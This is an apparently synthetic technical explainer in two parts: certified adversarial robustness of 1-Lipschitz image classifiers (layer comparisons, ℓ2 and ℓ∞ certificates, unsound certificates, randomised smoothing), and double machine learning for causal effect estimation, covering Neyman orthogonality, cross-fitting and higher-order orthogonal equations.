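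Prach and colleagues designed their comparison of seven layer types to be fair to both slow and fast methods. They gave every method the same architecture, loss, optimiser and training time (2, 10 or 24 hours on one graphics processor). For each combination of method, dataset and network size, they tried 16 random choices of learning rate and weight decay. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) summarises the comparison as showing that methods needing very different amounts of memory and computation reached quite similar robust accuracy.

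These comparisons suggest that imposing exact orthogonality on a network's convolutions adds little certified accuracy if training already pushes them towards it. They don't show that orthogonality is useless, because AOL and SLL layers end up nearly orthogonal after training, as Hu and colleagues note, and the dense layers that follow the convolutions in LiResNet appear to have been orthogonal in every version that Lai and colleagues tested. The stronger arguments for exact orthogonality are speed, in the case of LipNeXt, and a Lipschitz constant that needs no estimation.

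### Data and capacity

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller subsets so that every network used the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. That rate can't continue indefinitely, and on MNIST, where certified accuracy is already high, extra data helps less. Adding generated CIFAR-10 images kept improving the results, but the gains eventually shrank when the networks stayed the same size.

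Generated images also seem to help less than this rule predicts. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, adding four million of them raised LiResNet from 69.8% to 78.1%. The training set grew from 50,000 images to just over four million, or about 6.3 doublings, so each doubling added only 1.3 points on average. This may be partly because generated images are of lower quality and partly because the curve flattens.

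Prach and Lampert prove that, for any number of training examples n, there are problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but a robust one can't be learned from n examples. In their construction, each input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. One further coordinate has a tiny value whose sign reveals the label, so an ordinary classifier can always be right by using that sign. An attacker can set the tiny value to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function, which requires examples of nearly every combination of the ±1 coordinates. For 50,000 examples, the construction uses 22 of these coordinates, which have 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and the best possible robust accuracy, averaged over all such functions, is about 50.6%.

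CIFAR-10 has a somewhat similar structure, though it is much less extreme. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 orthogonal directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The directions after the first 512 contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone reached 85% test accuracy. A 1-Lipschitz network certified 9%, which is no better than guessing. Ordinary classifiers get much of their accuracy from variations so small that an attack can erase them.

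Lai and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a small Lipschitz constant limits a network's capacity to fit the data. They prove that low capacity sets a lower bound on the average margin loss on the training set, and they observe that in the networks they plotted, no training image had a margin above 2.0. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) also states that fitting the training data is generally harder for such networks than generalising.

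Prach and Lampert have since found evidence against this, at least for CIFAR-10. After 3,000 passes without data augmentation, a 1-Lipschitz network fitted the training set almost perfectly, even for perturbations of size 1, but did far worse on test images. Perturbations of that size require margins of 1.41, which is below the ceiling of 2.0, so the two sets of observations are compatible. Prach and Lampert expect capacity to matter more once there is much more data, and LipNeXt's steady gains from width on ImageNet are consistent with this.

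The architecture doesn't prevent ordinary generalisation either. Prach and Lampert built a single 1-Lipschitz design and trained it with different settings of the loss. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy but certified 0.0% of images at 36/255, while another gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. They found no setting that did well on both measures.

### What approximation theorems cover

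For two classes, requiring a Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't rule out any decision rule. Any classifier's score can be replaced with the distance to its decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The new score is 1-Lipschitz, gives the same answers, and makes the certified radius equal to the true distance to the boundary. The approximation theorems mentioned earlier cover such single-output functions on a bounded set of inputs, but they don't limit the size of the network needed or show that training on a finite dataset would find it.

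The question is still open for networks with several outputs, but one way to avoid it is to use a separate single-output network for each class. Two scores could then move in opposite directions at the full rate, so the certificate would divide the margin by 2 instead of √2, and the radius would be 29% smaller for the same margin.

Greater expressive power may not help much in practice. The thesis *Robust image classification with 1-Lipschitz networks* proves that the usual activation function has a shortcoming and proposes a replacement that avoids it, but the replacement barely improved robust accuracy.

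### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

If an attacker changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by at most η, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most √3,072·η ≈ 55.4η. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255, which is less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The certificate covers one-step changes to any 1,296 of the values, since √1,296 = 36, but not to all of them.

For ImageNet images at the usual resolution of 224 × 224, the same ℓ2 radius corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.09/255, and an ℓ2 radius of 1 corresponds to 0.66/255. Certifying the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in this way would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 and a margin of 2.46. This margin is larger than any Lai and colleagues saw on a training image in the networks they plotted.

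Lai and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with ℓ∞ budgets on their larger BRONet, which kept 68.8% accuracy at 2/255 and 21.0% at 8/255. Methods designed for ℓ∞ can prove 62.7% accuracy at 2/255 and 35.3% at 8/255. BRONet's ℓ2 certificate at 108/255 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255, where it covers 42.5% of images. Lai and colleagues call their network competitive in ℓ∞. That is fair for attacks at 2/255, but its provable accuracy near that budget is about 20 points below that of the specialised methods, and at 8/255 its accuracy under attack is lower than the accuracy those methods can prove.

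Orthogonal layers don't have a useful ℓ∞ counterpart. The only linear maps that preserve the ℓ∞ norm of every input are those that reorder the entries and flip signs, which leaves almost nothing to learn. Other orthogonal matrices can increase the ℓ∞ norm considerably. For example, the 64 × 64 Hadamard matrix, scaled to be orthogonal, has entries of ±1/8, so changing every input coordinate by η, with the right signs, changes one output coordinate by 64 × η/8 = 8η.

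A designer can instead limit every layer's ℓ∞ constant to 1, which means the absolute values in each row of its matrix sum to at most 1. This reduces the range of functions the network can represent. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz Constant as a Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that ReLU networks under such constraints can't represent even the absolute value function. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved broader limits for standard ℓ∞ Lipschitz networks, which appear with as few as two inputs. Networks that sort their values or use ℓ∞ distances can avoid these limits.

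### When a certificate is wrong

The proof of the certificate assumes exact arithmetic and a correct upper bound on L, but real software can violate both assumptions. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who formally verified a certification program and found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo. In one demonstration, that code certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for an even larger share of the images.

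Underestimating L is particularly dangerous because the certificate divides by it. Many programs estimate a layer's largest singular value with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true value from below. For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, a starting vector split equally between the two directions gives a first estimate of 0.95. If twelve layers all had this error, the program would compute the product of their constants as 0.55 instead of 1, and the certified radius would be 1.8 times its correct value. More iterations make the error tiny, but the estimate is still slightly too low. Gram iteration, an alternative that Brau and colleagues recommend, approaches the true value from above.

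Exactly orthogonal layers don't need this estimate, but some rely on other approximations. When Lai and colleagues started LOT's iterative calculation from ordinary random weights, the result was still not orthogonal after 50 iterations, five times the recommended number. SOC's shortened series can leave a layer with a Lipschitz constant slightly above 1. If such errors brought a network's true constant to 1.10, a margin of 0.20 would certify a radius of only 33/255.

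Rounding affects every method. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by keeping only about two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues caution that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. A careful implementation would compute the final certificates in higher precision and subtract an allowance for rounding from each margin.

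Attacks can show that a certificate is unsound, but they can't prove that one is sound. Lai and colleagues checked that accuracy under AutoAttack was higher than certified accuracy at every budget they tested. This is a weak test, because with a gap of 6 to 22 points, many certificates could be false without the test detecting them. Attacking each certified image within its own certified radius is a better test, since a single success would show that a certificate is false.

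### Randomised smoothing

The main alternative for ℓ2 certificates works with any classifier, including transformers. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the top two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B under noise with standard deviation σ, the certified radius is

(σ/2)·(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. Brau and colleagues show that this too is a Lipschitz certificate. After the conversion by Ψ⁻¹, each class's score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original classifier was like. The noise takes over the role of the orthogonal layers.

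Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. The program can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, which takes thousands or tens of thousands of passes per image, so most published evaluations use at most 1,000 test images. Sampling error can also produce a false certificate, usually with a probability below 0.1%. Hu and colleagues consider even that too high for security-critical uses, though a deterministic certificate is safer only if its software is correct.

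Smoothing may still be the better choice when accuracy matters more than speed. Prach and colleagues say it achieves state-of-the-art robustness when preceded by a denoising step. Hu and colleagues' ImageNet table includes only Lipschitz networks, so their 22.4% at radius 1 isn't a record for certified accuracy in general. In Prach and Lampert's data experiments, smoothing's estimated performance also kept improving well as they added generated images, while the gains of their 1-Lipschitz networks tapered off.

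## Estimating an effect with orthogonal equations

Double machine learning (DML) uses a Neyman-orthogonal equation to estimate an effect, such as the effect of price on sales. In simulations, its 95% confidence intervals contain the true effect about 95% of the time when the nuisance models predict well, but can miss it far more often when the models predict poorly. No choice of equation corrects for an unmeasured factor.

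### The partially linear model

Take again the seller who wants to know how price affects sales. Comparing weeks with high and low prices can mislead, because many shops raise prices before a holiday, when people buy more anyway. A factor like this, which affects both price and sales, is called a confounder. Here are four made-up weeks:

| Week | Price | Sales | Price minus average for that kind of week | Sales minus average for that kind of week |
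|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 12 | −1 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 6 | 8 | 1 | −2 |
| Holiday | 6 | 18 | −1 | 2 |
| Holiday | 8 | 14 | 1 | −2 |

Within each kind of week, raising the price by 2 lowers sales by 4, so the true effect is −2 per unit of price. The best-fitting straight line through the raw prices and sales has a slope of +0.5, as if higher prices increased sales. A line through the last two columns has a slope of exactly −2.

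Real markets have hundreds of relevant features, so an analyst can't simply average within groups. The partially linear model, which Robinson analysed in 1988, allows for any number of them:

Y = θT + f(X) + ε

T = g(X) + η

Here Y is sales, T is the price and X is the list of features. The target is θ, the effect of price on sales. The nuisance functions are f, which describes how the features affect sales directly, and g, which describes how they affect the price. The noise ε averages zero for any features and price, and η, the part of the price that the features don't explain, averages zero for any features. In the four weeks above, θ is −2, f is 20 and g is 5 in ordinary weeks, and f is 30 and g is 7 in holiday weeks.

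### The error in the direct approach

The obvious method is to learn f with machine learning, subtract the prediction f̂(X) from sales and regress what is left on price. This means choosing θ so that (Y − f̂(X) − θT)·T averages zero. Let Δf = f̂ − f be the error in the learned function, and suppose that f̂ comes from separate data. Even with unlimited data for the final regression, the estimate then has a bias of

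−E[Δf·T] / E[T²]

where E stands for the average over the population. Halving the error in f̂ only halves the bias.

These errors don't average out, because machine-learning methods reduce variance by allowing some systematic error. In *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016), Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues tried the direct approach with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. The true f was a smooth function of a few variables, which should have suited the forest, but the estimates were still badly biased.

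### Regressing residuals on residuals

The remedy is to remove the predictable part of both variables. Let q(X) be the average of Y given the features. Substituting the second equation of the model into the first gives q = f + θg, and therefore

Y − q(X) = θη + ε

The part of sales that the features can't predict equals θ times the part of the price that they can't predict, plus noise. The analyst learns q̂ by predicting sales from the features and ĝ by predicting the price from them. Regressing the sales residual Y − q̂ on the price residual T − ĝ then gives the estimate of θ. When every step is an ordinary linear regression, this method gives the same coefficient as a single regression on the price and features together, which is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem.

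To find the bias, write Δq = q̂ − q and Δg = ĝ − g. The sales residual is θη + ε − Δq and the price residual is η − Δg. With models trained on separate data, η and ε are uncorrelated with the errors and with each other. The average product of the two residuals is therefore θE[η²] + E[Δq·Δg], and the average squared price residual is E[η²] + E[Δg²]. Dividing the first by the second and subtracting θ leaves a bias of

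(E[Δq·Δg] − θE[Δg²]) / (E[η²] + E[Δg²])

Every term in the numerator is a product of two errors. Suppose both models are off by 0.1 in the same direction, η has a variance of 1 and θ = 3. The bias is then (0.01 − 0.03)/1.01, or about −0.02. With θ = −3, a more natural sign for the effect of a price, the bias is about +0.04.

The next table repeats the calculation for other error sizes with θ = 3. For the direct approach, it assumes that g is +1 or −1 equally often and that f̂ errs in the same direction as g.

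| Size of the errors | Bias, direct approach | Bias, residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.077 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.020 |
| 0.05 | −0.025 | −0.005 |
| 0.01 | −0.005 | −0.0002 |

Squaring makes small errors much smaller, but it doesn't help with large ones. In the top row, the orthogonal method is the more biased of the two.

Errors in the two models also affect the bias differently. If ĝ is exact, an error in q̂ causes no bias. In the four-week example, predicting holiday sales as 15 instead of 16 still gives an estimate of −2. If q̂ is exact and ĝ is not, the bias is −θE[Δg²]/(E[η²] + E[Δg²]), which pulls the estimate towards zero.

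### The derivative condition

Neyman orthogonality expresses this insensitivity as a derivative. The residual method solves an equation that sets the average of

(Y − q(X) − θ(T − g(X)))·(T − g(X))

to zero. To test it, keep θ at its true value and move the nuisance functions away from theirs by a fraction λ of the errors, to q + λΔq and g + λΔg. The first bracket becomes ε − λ(Δq − θΔg) and the second becomes η − λΔg. The average of their product is

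λ²(E[Δq·Δg] − θE[Δg²])

Its derivative with respect to λ is zero at λ = 0 for any errors Δq and Δg, so the equation is Neyman-orthogonal. The same test on the direct approach gives −λE[Δf·T], whose derivative, −E[Δf·T], is generally not zero when the features affect the price.

Neyman introduced the condition in 1959 for hypothesis tests in models with a few nuisance parameters. His C(α) test starts from the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the target parameter. This slope usually changes when the nuisance parameters are slightly wrong. To cancel that change to first order, Neyman subtracted a multiple of the slope with respect to the nuisance parameters. In a linear model, the result is the sales residual multiplied by the part of the price that a linear function of the features can't predict. Chernozhukov and colleagues extended the idea to nuisance functions learned by almost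 any machine-learning method and combined it with data splitting.

### The procedure

1. Divide the observations at random into K groups of about equal size, called folds. Five or ten is usual. Observations that depend on each other, such as repeated records from one shop, should go in the same fold.
2. For each fold, train q̂ and ĝ on all the other folds.
3. Use these models to predict sales and price in the fold left out, and compute the residuals Ỹ = Y − q̂(X) and T̃ = T − ĝ(X).
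4. Pool the residuals from all the folds and compute θ̂ = ΣT̃Ỹ / ΣT̃².
5. Compute the standard error, √(Σ T̃²(Ỹ − θ̂T̃)²) / ΣT̃². The 95% confidence interval is θ̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
6. Repeat everything with new random folds and report the median estimate.

Steps 1 to 3 are called cross-fitting. Splitting the data once into halves would also separate training from estimation, but each half would be used for only one of them. With five folds, every model trains on 80% of the data and every observation contributes to the final estimate.

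An analyst could instead solve for θ in each fold and average the estimates. Chernozhukov and colleagues generally recommend pooling, because the denominator ΣT̃² is more stable over the whole sample than in a single fold. They also found that four or five folds worked better than two.

Step 6 adds each estimate's squared standard error to its squared distance from the median estimate. The final standard error is the square root of the median of these sums, so it includes the variation between splits.

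### How accurate the models must be

By the theorem of Chernozhukov and colleagues, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true θ in large samples, with the same variance as if the analyst had known q and g. The standard error in step 5 therefore needs no correction for estimating q and g with machine learning.

It is enough for the errors in both models to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), because their squares then become negligible next to the sampling error, which shrinks like n^(−1/2). The n^(−1/4) rate is fairly slow: when the sample grows from 10,000 to a million, n^(−1/4) falls only from 0.1 to 0.032, while n^(−1/2) falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

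Errors of exactly n^(−1/4) are not small enough. In the worked example, the errors are 0.1, which is n^(−1/4) for a sample of 10,000. If the noise ε has a variance of 1, the standard error is about 0.01 and the bias is −0.02, so the 95% interval would contain the true effect only about half the time.

The exact condition is weaker for q̂ than for ĝ. The theorem requires the error in ĝ, multiplied by the sum of the errors in ĝ and q̂, to shrink faster than n^(−1/2). A very good price model can therefore make up for a mediocre sales model. For example, if θ = 3, ĝ is off by 0.02 and q̂ is off by 0.3, the bias is at most about 0.007. If the seller sets prices by a known random rule, g needs no estimation, and q̂ only has to converge, however slowly.

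It is less clear whether common methods meet the condition. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theory. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, converges fast enough when only a few features matter. Neural networks and random forests have similar guarantees if the true function is smooth enough or has a suitable structure, though forests must also be built in particular ways. Many of these results don't cover standard software with default settings. If the true function depends on many features and has no simplifying structure, no known method reaches n^(−1/4).

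### Why the data must be split

Orthogonality deals with errors that are unrelated to the noise in the data used for the final regression. A model trained on that same data has errors that are related to the noise, because it has fitted some of it. Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial f̂ that moves each prediction a small fraction a of the way towards the observed outcome:

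f̂(Xᵢ) = f(Xᵢ) + a·(Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

Let a = n^(−0.4), which shrinks much faster than n^(−1/4) and is about 0.025 for 10,000 observations. Since Y − f = θT + ε, subtracting this f̂ from sales also removes 2.5% of the price effect. Even if the analyst knows g exactly, the estimate of an effect of 3 is about 2.925. The bias is more than seven times the standard error of 0.01, and this ratio increases as the sample grows.

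Cross-fitting removes the connection because the prediction for each observation comes from a model trained without that observation. The products of model error and noise then average close to zero. In the simulation that Chernozhukov and colleagues ran with this f̂, two-fold cross-fitting removed the bias without noticeably increasing the spread of the estimates.

The older alternative to cross-fitting is to limit the complexity of the learned functions through Donsker conditions. These conditions rule out many machine-learning methods when the number of features grows with the sample. The difference can be large even for the lasso. Suppose that s₁ features matter for sales and s₂ for the price. Ignoring logarithmic factors, cross-fitting requires s₁s₂ to be much smaller than the sample size n, while the theory without sample splitting requires s₁² + s₂² to be much smaller than n. With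 n = 10,000, 500 relevant features for sales and two for the price, the product is 1,000 but the sum of squares is 250,004.

### What the equation can't fix

The model assumes that X includes every confounder. If the seller in the four-week example had no record of which weeks were holidays, the best predictions would be 6 for price and 13 for sales every week. The residual method would then give +0.5, the same wrong answer as the raw data. More data and better learners would only narrow the confidence interval around it. Judging whether X is complete usually requires knowledge of the market beyond the data.

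The price must also vary for reasons that the features don't explain. If a formula based on the features set every price, η would always be zero and nobody could separate the effect of price from the effect of the features. Too little variation also makes the estimate worse. In the worked example, reducing the variance of η from 1 to 0.05 changes the bias from −0.02 to −0.33, while the standard error rises only from 0.01 to about 0.045. For a yes-or-no treatment, the matching requirement is overlap, which means that at every value of the features, some people receive the treatment and others don't.

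Finally, in the partially linear model, price has the same effect everywhere. If the effect actually varies, the residual method estimates a weighted average, with more weight where the unexplained price variance is larger. Suppose ordinary and holiday weeks are equally common. The effect is −1 in ordinary weeks and −3 in holiday weeks, and the unexplained price variance is 1 in ordinary weeks and 4 in holiday weeks. The method gives −2.6, while the plain average is −2.

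### Learning an effect that varies

When the effect itself depends on the features, the target is a function θ(X). A natural way to learn it is to minimise the average of

(Y − q̂(X) − θ(X)·(T − ĝ(X)))²

If θ is a single number, this gives the residual regression again. In *Orthogonal Statistical Learning*, Foster and Syrgkanis (2019) analyse losses of this general kind, where θ can be anything from a linear function to a neural network. Their procedure learns the nuisance functions on one half of the data and θ on the other.

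The four conditions of their main theorem concern the true loss, which is the average loss over the whole population, and its minimiser θ*, the best function in the class the analyst searches.

- **Orthogonality.** The slope of the loss at θ*, in the direction of any other candidate, must not change to first order when the nuisance functions move away from their true values.
- **First-order optimality.** No small step from θ* towards another candidate may lower the loss. This holds automatically if the class contains every mixture of θ* and another candidate.
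- **Strong convexity.** The loss must curve upwards as predictions move away from θ*, at a rate of at least λ. For the loss above, this requires enough unexplained variation in price.
- **Smoothness.** The relevant second and third derivatives must be bounded.

With high probability, the squared error of the learned function is then at most

(4/λ)·R + C·r⁴

where R is the excess loss of the second stage when it treats the learned nuisance functions as correct, r is the error in those functions, and C depends on the curvature and smoothness. The fourth power comes from a balance between slope and curvature. Because of orthogonality, wrong nuisance functions tilt the loss at θ* by an amount of order r². Against a fixed curvature, this tilt moves the minimum by a distance of order r², and squaring that distance gives r⁴.

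The fourth power is therefore no stronger than the earlier result, which was about the error rather than its square. If C = 1 and r = 0.1, errors in the nuisance functions add 0.0001 to the squared error, and so at most 0.01 to the error. When the target is a simple function whose squared error would shrink like 1/n, the nuisance errors must again shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/4). The nuisance errors can be larger when the target is more complex. If its squared error would shrink only like n^(−1/2), nuisance errors of order n^(−1/8) do not slow that rate.

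Some problems have no curvature, such as when a seller decides which customers should get a discount and the expected profit is a linear function of those yes-or-no choices. Foster and Syrgkanis show that the excess loss then depends on the square of the nuisance errors, if orthogonality holds at every candidate θ and not just at the best one. The excess loss in such problems typically shrinks only like n^(−1/2) even when the nuisance functions are known, so nuisance errors that shrink like n^(−1/4) are small enough here too.

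Unlike the theorem of Chernozhukov and colleagues, these results allow θ* to be an approximation of the truth. However, they only bound the error of the learned function and don't provide a confidence interval.

### Behaviour in finite samples

The theorems describe large samples, so simulations have to show how well the method works at realistic sizes. Ahrens and colleagues based one on data about 9,915 American households, some of them eligible for a 401(k) retirement savings plan. They fitted random forests to the real data and used them to generate new eligibility and new savings, so that they knew the true effect, about $6,889. For a yes-or-no treatment, the standard orthogonal equation combines a model of the outcome with a model of the probability of treatment. The alternatives use only one of the two models. Each row summarises 10,000 simulated datasets:

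| Models in the equation | Orthogonal | Cross-fitted | Average bias ($) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (DML) | Yes | Yes | 47 | 94.5% |
| Both | Yes | No | 142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome only | No | Yes | 595 | 83.4% |
| Outcome only | No | No | 644 | 81.5% |
| Probability only | No | Yes | 756 | 85.1% |
| Probability only | No | No | 747 | 85.3% |

Orthogonality matters most here, and cross-fitting adds a few percentage points of coverage once the equation is orthogonal. The comparison favours the alternatives because their intervals use the true spread of the estimates, which a real analyst wouldn't know. But it also favours DML, since random forests both generated the data and estimated the nuisance functions.

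Cross-fitting can matter far more. In another simulation, Ahrens and colleagues used 200 instruments, which are variables that shift the treatment but affect the outcome only through it. Every method used an orthogonal equation. With 1,000 observations, the two methods without cross-fitting produced intervals that never contained the true effect. With cross-fitting, coverage was 93.8% for a linear model and 95.9% for boosted trees, which build a prediction from many small decision trees in sequence. In *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Inference with Many Weak Instruments* (2025), coverage also collapsed without cross-fold splitting and stayed near 95% with it, even at a sample size of 30.

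*Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) tested estimators on IHDP, a benchmark based on an infant-health trial, and detected no shortfall in coverage without cross-fitting. Cross-fitting still raised coverage there, but it also adds variation from the random choice of folds.

That variation is often modest. In a study of hospital admissions and medical spending, Ahrens and colleagues repeated the procedure with five random splits. One estimate, based on 404 households, ranged from $3,204 to $3,486, a spread of about 30% of its standard error. Another, based on 228 households, ranged from −$577 to −$1,857. They suggest treating large differences between splits as a warning that the sample is too small or the models unstable.

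The choice of learner can make a much bigger difference. Ahrens and colleagues also reanalysed 258,352 job postings on Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to estimate how the payment offered affects the time taken to fill a job, allowing for the text of the job description. Twelve learners gave estimates from −3.9 to 2.1. The two extreme estimates had standard errors above 3, so their wide intervals were at least a sign that those models had learned little. Three versions of boosted trees predicted far better and gave estimates between −0.04 and −0.06. A weighted combination of all twelve learners gave −0.054, with a standard error of 0.020.

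Cross-fitting already produces predictions for data outside the training set, so researchers can use them to compare learners without fitting more models. In the MTurk data, boosted trees explained about 86% of the variation in filling time and 74% of the variation in pay, while the neural networks explained less than 4% and 22%. This comparison shows which learner is better, but not whether the best one is good enough, because the unexplained 14% of the variation in filling time could be pure noise or could include structure that the model missed. Ahrens and colleagues recommend trying a varied set of learners, including simple linear models, and taking large disagreements between them seriously.

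DML can also be clearly biased in a setting that seems to suit it. Mackey and colleagues simulated the pricing problem with 5,000 observations, linear nuisance functions and 1,000 features, of which 100 mattered. The true effect was 3, but the standard orthogonal estimates centred on 2.78. With so many relevant features, the squares and products of the errors were still too large to ignore. Using an equation with a stronger form of orthogonality removed almost all of the bias.

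## When stronger orthogonality is impossible

Double machine learning leaves a bias made up of squares and products of the nuisance models' errors. A more strongly orthogonal equation would leave only terms of third or higher order. In the partially linear model, such an equation can give a usable estimate only if the treatment noise η, the part of the price that the features don't explain, is not Gaussian. With Gaussian noise, no method that starts from black-box nuisance estimates can improve on the rate of double machine learning. With other noise, the gain can be large, but the estimate has somewhat more variance, and the gain disappears as the noise gets closer to Gaussian.

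### Orthogonality of higher order

Mackey and colleagues call an equation k-th order orthogonal if all its derivatives with respect to the nuisance functions, up to order k and including mixed ones, have mean zero given the features when evaluated at the true functions. The standard equation, which multiplies Y − q(X) − θ(T − g(X)) by the price residual T − g(X), is first-order orthogonal but not second-order orthogonal, because its mixed derivative with respect to q and g is 1 and its second derivative with respect to g is −2θ. These two derivatives produce the leftover bias term E[Δq·Δg] − θE[Δg²].

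With k-th order orthogonality, the terms up to order k in a Taylor expansion in the nuisance errors average out. If the errors have size r, the first remaining term is of order r^(k+1). This term is negligible next to the n^(−1/2) sampling error if r shrinks faster than n^(−1/(2k+2)), so a higher k allows the nuisance estimates to converge more slowly.

| Order k | Required rate | Value at n = 10,000 | Value at n = 1,000,000 |
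|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/4) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2 | n^(−1/6) | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 3 | n^(−1/8) | 0.32 | 0.18 |

With a million observations, second-order orthogonality therefore allows nuisance errors about three times as large as first-order orthogonality does. But the theorem uses a stricter measure of those errors, which for k = 2 is the sixth root of the average sixth power and gives large errors more weight. A model that is exactly right for 99% of customers and off by 1 for the rest has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, but an error of 0.46 by this measure.

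### The Gaussian barrier

Mackey and colleagues prove that if η is Gaussian given the features, every smooth second-order orthogonal equation has an expected slope of zero in θ at the true value. An estimate's standard error is normally the sampling noise in the equation divided by that slope, which is undefined when the slope is zero. Under mild conditions, they also show that no such equation gives an estimate whose error shrinks like n^(−1/2), even if the equation's expected value is zero only at the true θ, as with (θ − 3)³ when the true value is 3.

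The proof uses the fact that m, the expression averaged in the equation, must average to zero whatever the true θ, f and g are. Subscripts denote derivatives, so m_Y is the derivative of m with respect to sales. All averages below are for fixed features.

1. Raising the true f slightly raises sales by the same amount, and m must still average zero. Therefore E[m_Y] + E[m_f] = 0. First-order orthogonality makes the second term zero, so E[m_Y] = 0. Raising the true g gives E[m_T] = 0 in the same way.
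2. The first derivatives also average zero in every true model, so the same argument applies to them. With second-order orthogonality, it gives E[m_YY] = 0 and E[m_TY] = 0.
3. Raising the true θ raises sales in proportion to the price, so E[T·m_Y] + E[m_θ] = 0. Since T = g + η and E[m_Y] = 0, the slope in θ is E[m_θ] = −E[η·m_Y].
4. Stein's lemma says that a Gaussian η with mean zero and variance σ² satisfies E[η·h(η)] = σ²·E[h′(η)] for any smooth function h. Here η affects m_Y both through the price and, multiplied by θ, through sales. The slope is therefore −σ²·E[m_TY + θ·m_YY], which step 2 has already shown to be zero.

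Only the last step needs η to be Gaussian. Applying Stein's lemma to h(η) = η^r gives a relation between the moments of a Gaussian:

E[η^(r+1)] = r·E[η²]·E[η^(r−1)]

For r = 3, the relation means that the fourth moment is three times the squared variance. Among distributions with mean zero, only Gaussians satisfy it for every r from 2 upwards.

### An equation for other kinds of noise

Mackey and colleagues turn this broken relation into an estimating equation. They replace the second factor of the standard equation, T − g(X), with a polynomial in it. Writing w for T − g(X), the new equation sets the average of

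(Y − q(X) − θw)·(w^r − E[η^r] − r·w·E[η^(r−1)])

to zero, where the expectations may depend on the features. The expected slope in θ is −(E[η^(r+1)] − r·E[η²]·E[η^(r−1)]), which is exactly the amount by which the noise breaks the Gaussian relation. For r = 2 this is minus the third moment, so the equation needs skewed noise. For r = 3 it needs a fourth moment different from the Gaussian value.

Their example is a company that offers random discounts to learn about demand. The price noise takes four values:

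| η | Probability | η² × probability | η³ × probability | η⁴ × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1625 | 0.081 | 0.041 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 0.10 | 0.2250 | −0.338 | 0.506 |
| −3.5 | 0.05 | 0.6125 | −2.144 | 7.503 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | −2.4 | 8.05 |

A Gaussian with variance 1 has a third moment of 0 and a fourth moment of 3. Both equations therefore work here, with slopes of 2.4 and −5.05.

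The size of the improvement can be calculated for the earlier example, with a true effect of 3 and models of sales and price that both predict too high by the same amount. Suppose also that the moments of η are known:

| Size of the errors | Bias, standard equation | Bias, r = 2 | Bias, r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.071 | −0.013 |
| 0.2 | −0.077 | −0.006 | −0.0005 |
| 0.1 | −0.020 | −0.0008 | −0.00003 |

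In practice, the analyst must also estimate the moments of η. Mackey and colleagues treat E[η^r] as another nuisance quantity. All the required derivatives of the equation are then zero except the two that mix E[η^r] with q and with g. The error in the estimated moment, multiplied by the error in either model, must therefore be small compared with n^(−1/2). This condition is easy to meet when the noise is independent of the features, because the moment is then a single number rather than a function.

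### The simulation

Mackey and colleagues tried the r = 3 equation on the pricing simulation described earlier, which had 5,000 observations, 1,000 features and a true effect of 3. Only 100 of the features were relevant, and these affected both sales and price. The lasso estimated both nuisance functions. The new equation needs an extra split of the data, with one quarter for the moments of η and another for θ, and they rotated the parts to use all the data.

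| Equation | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.78 | 0.022 |
| Second-order, r = 3 | 3.00 | 0.032 |

The standard estimate's bias is ten times its standard deviation, so its 95% confidence intervals would almost never contain the true effect. The second-order estimates vary 45% more, but their typical error is about one seventh as large.

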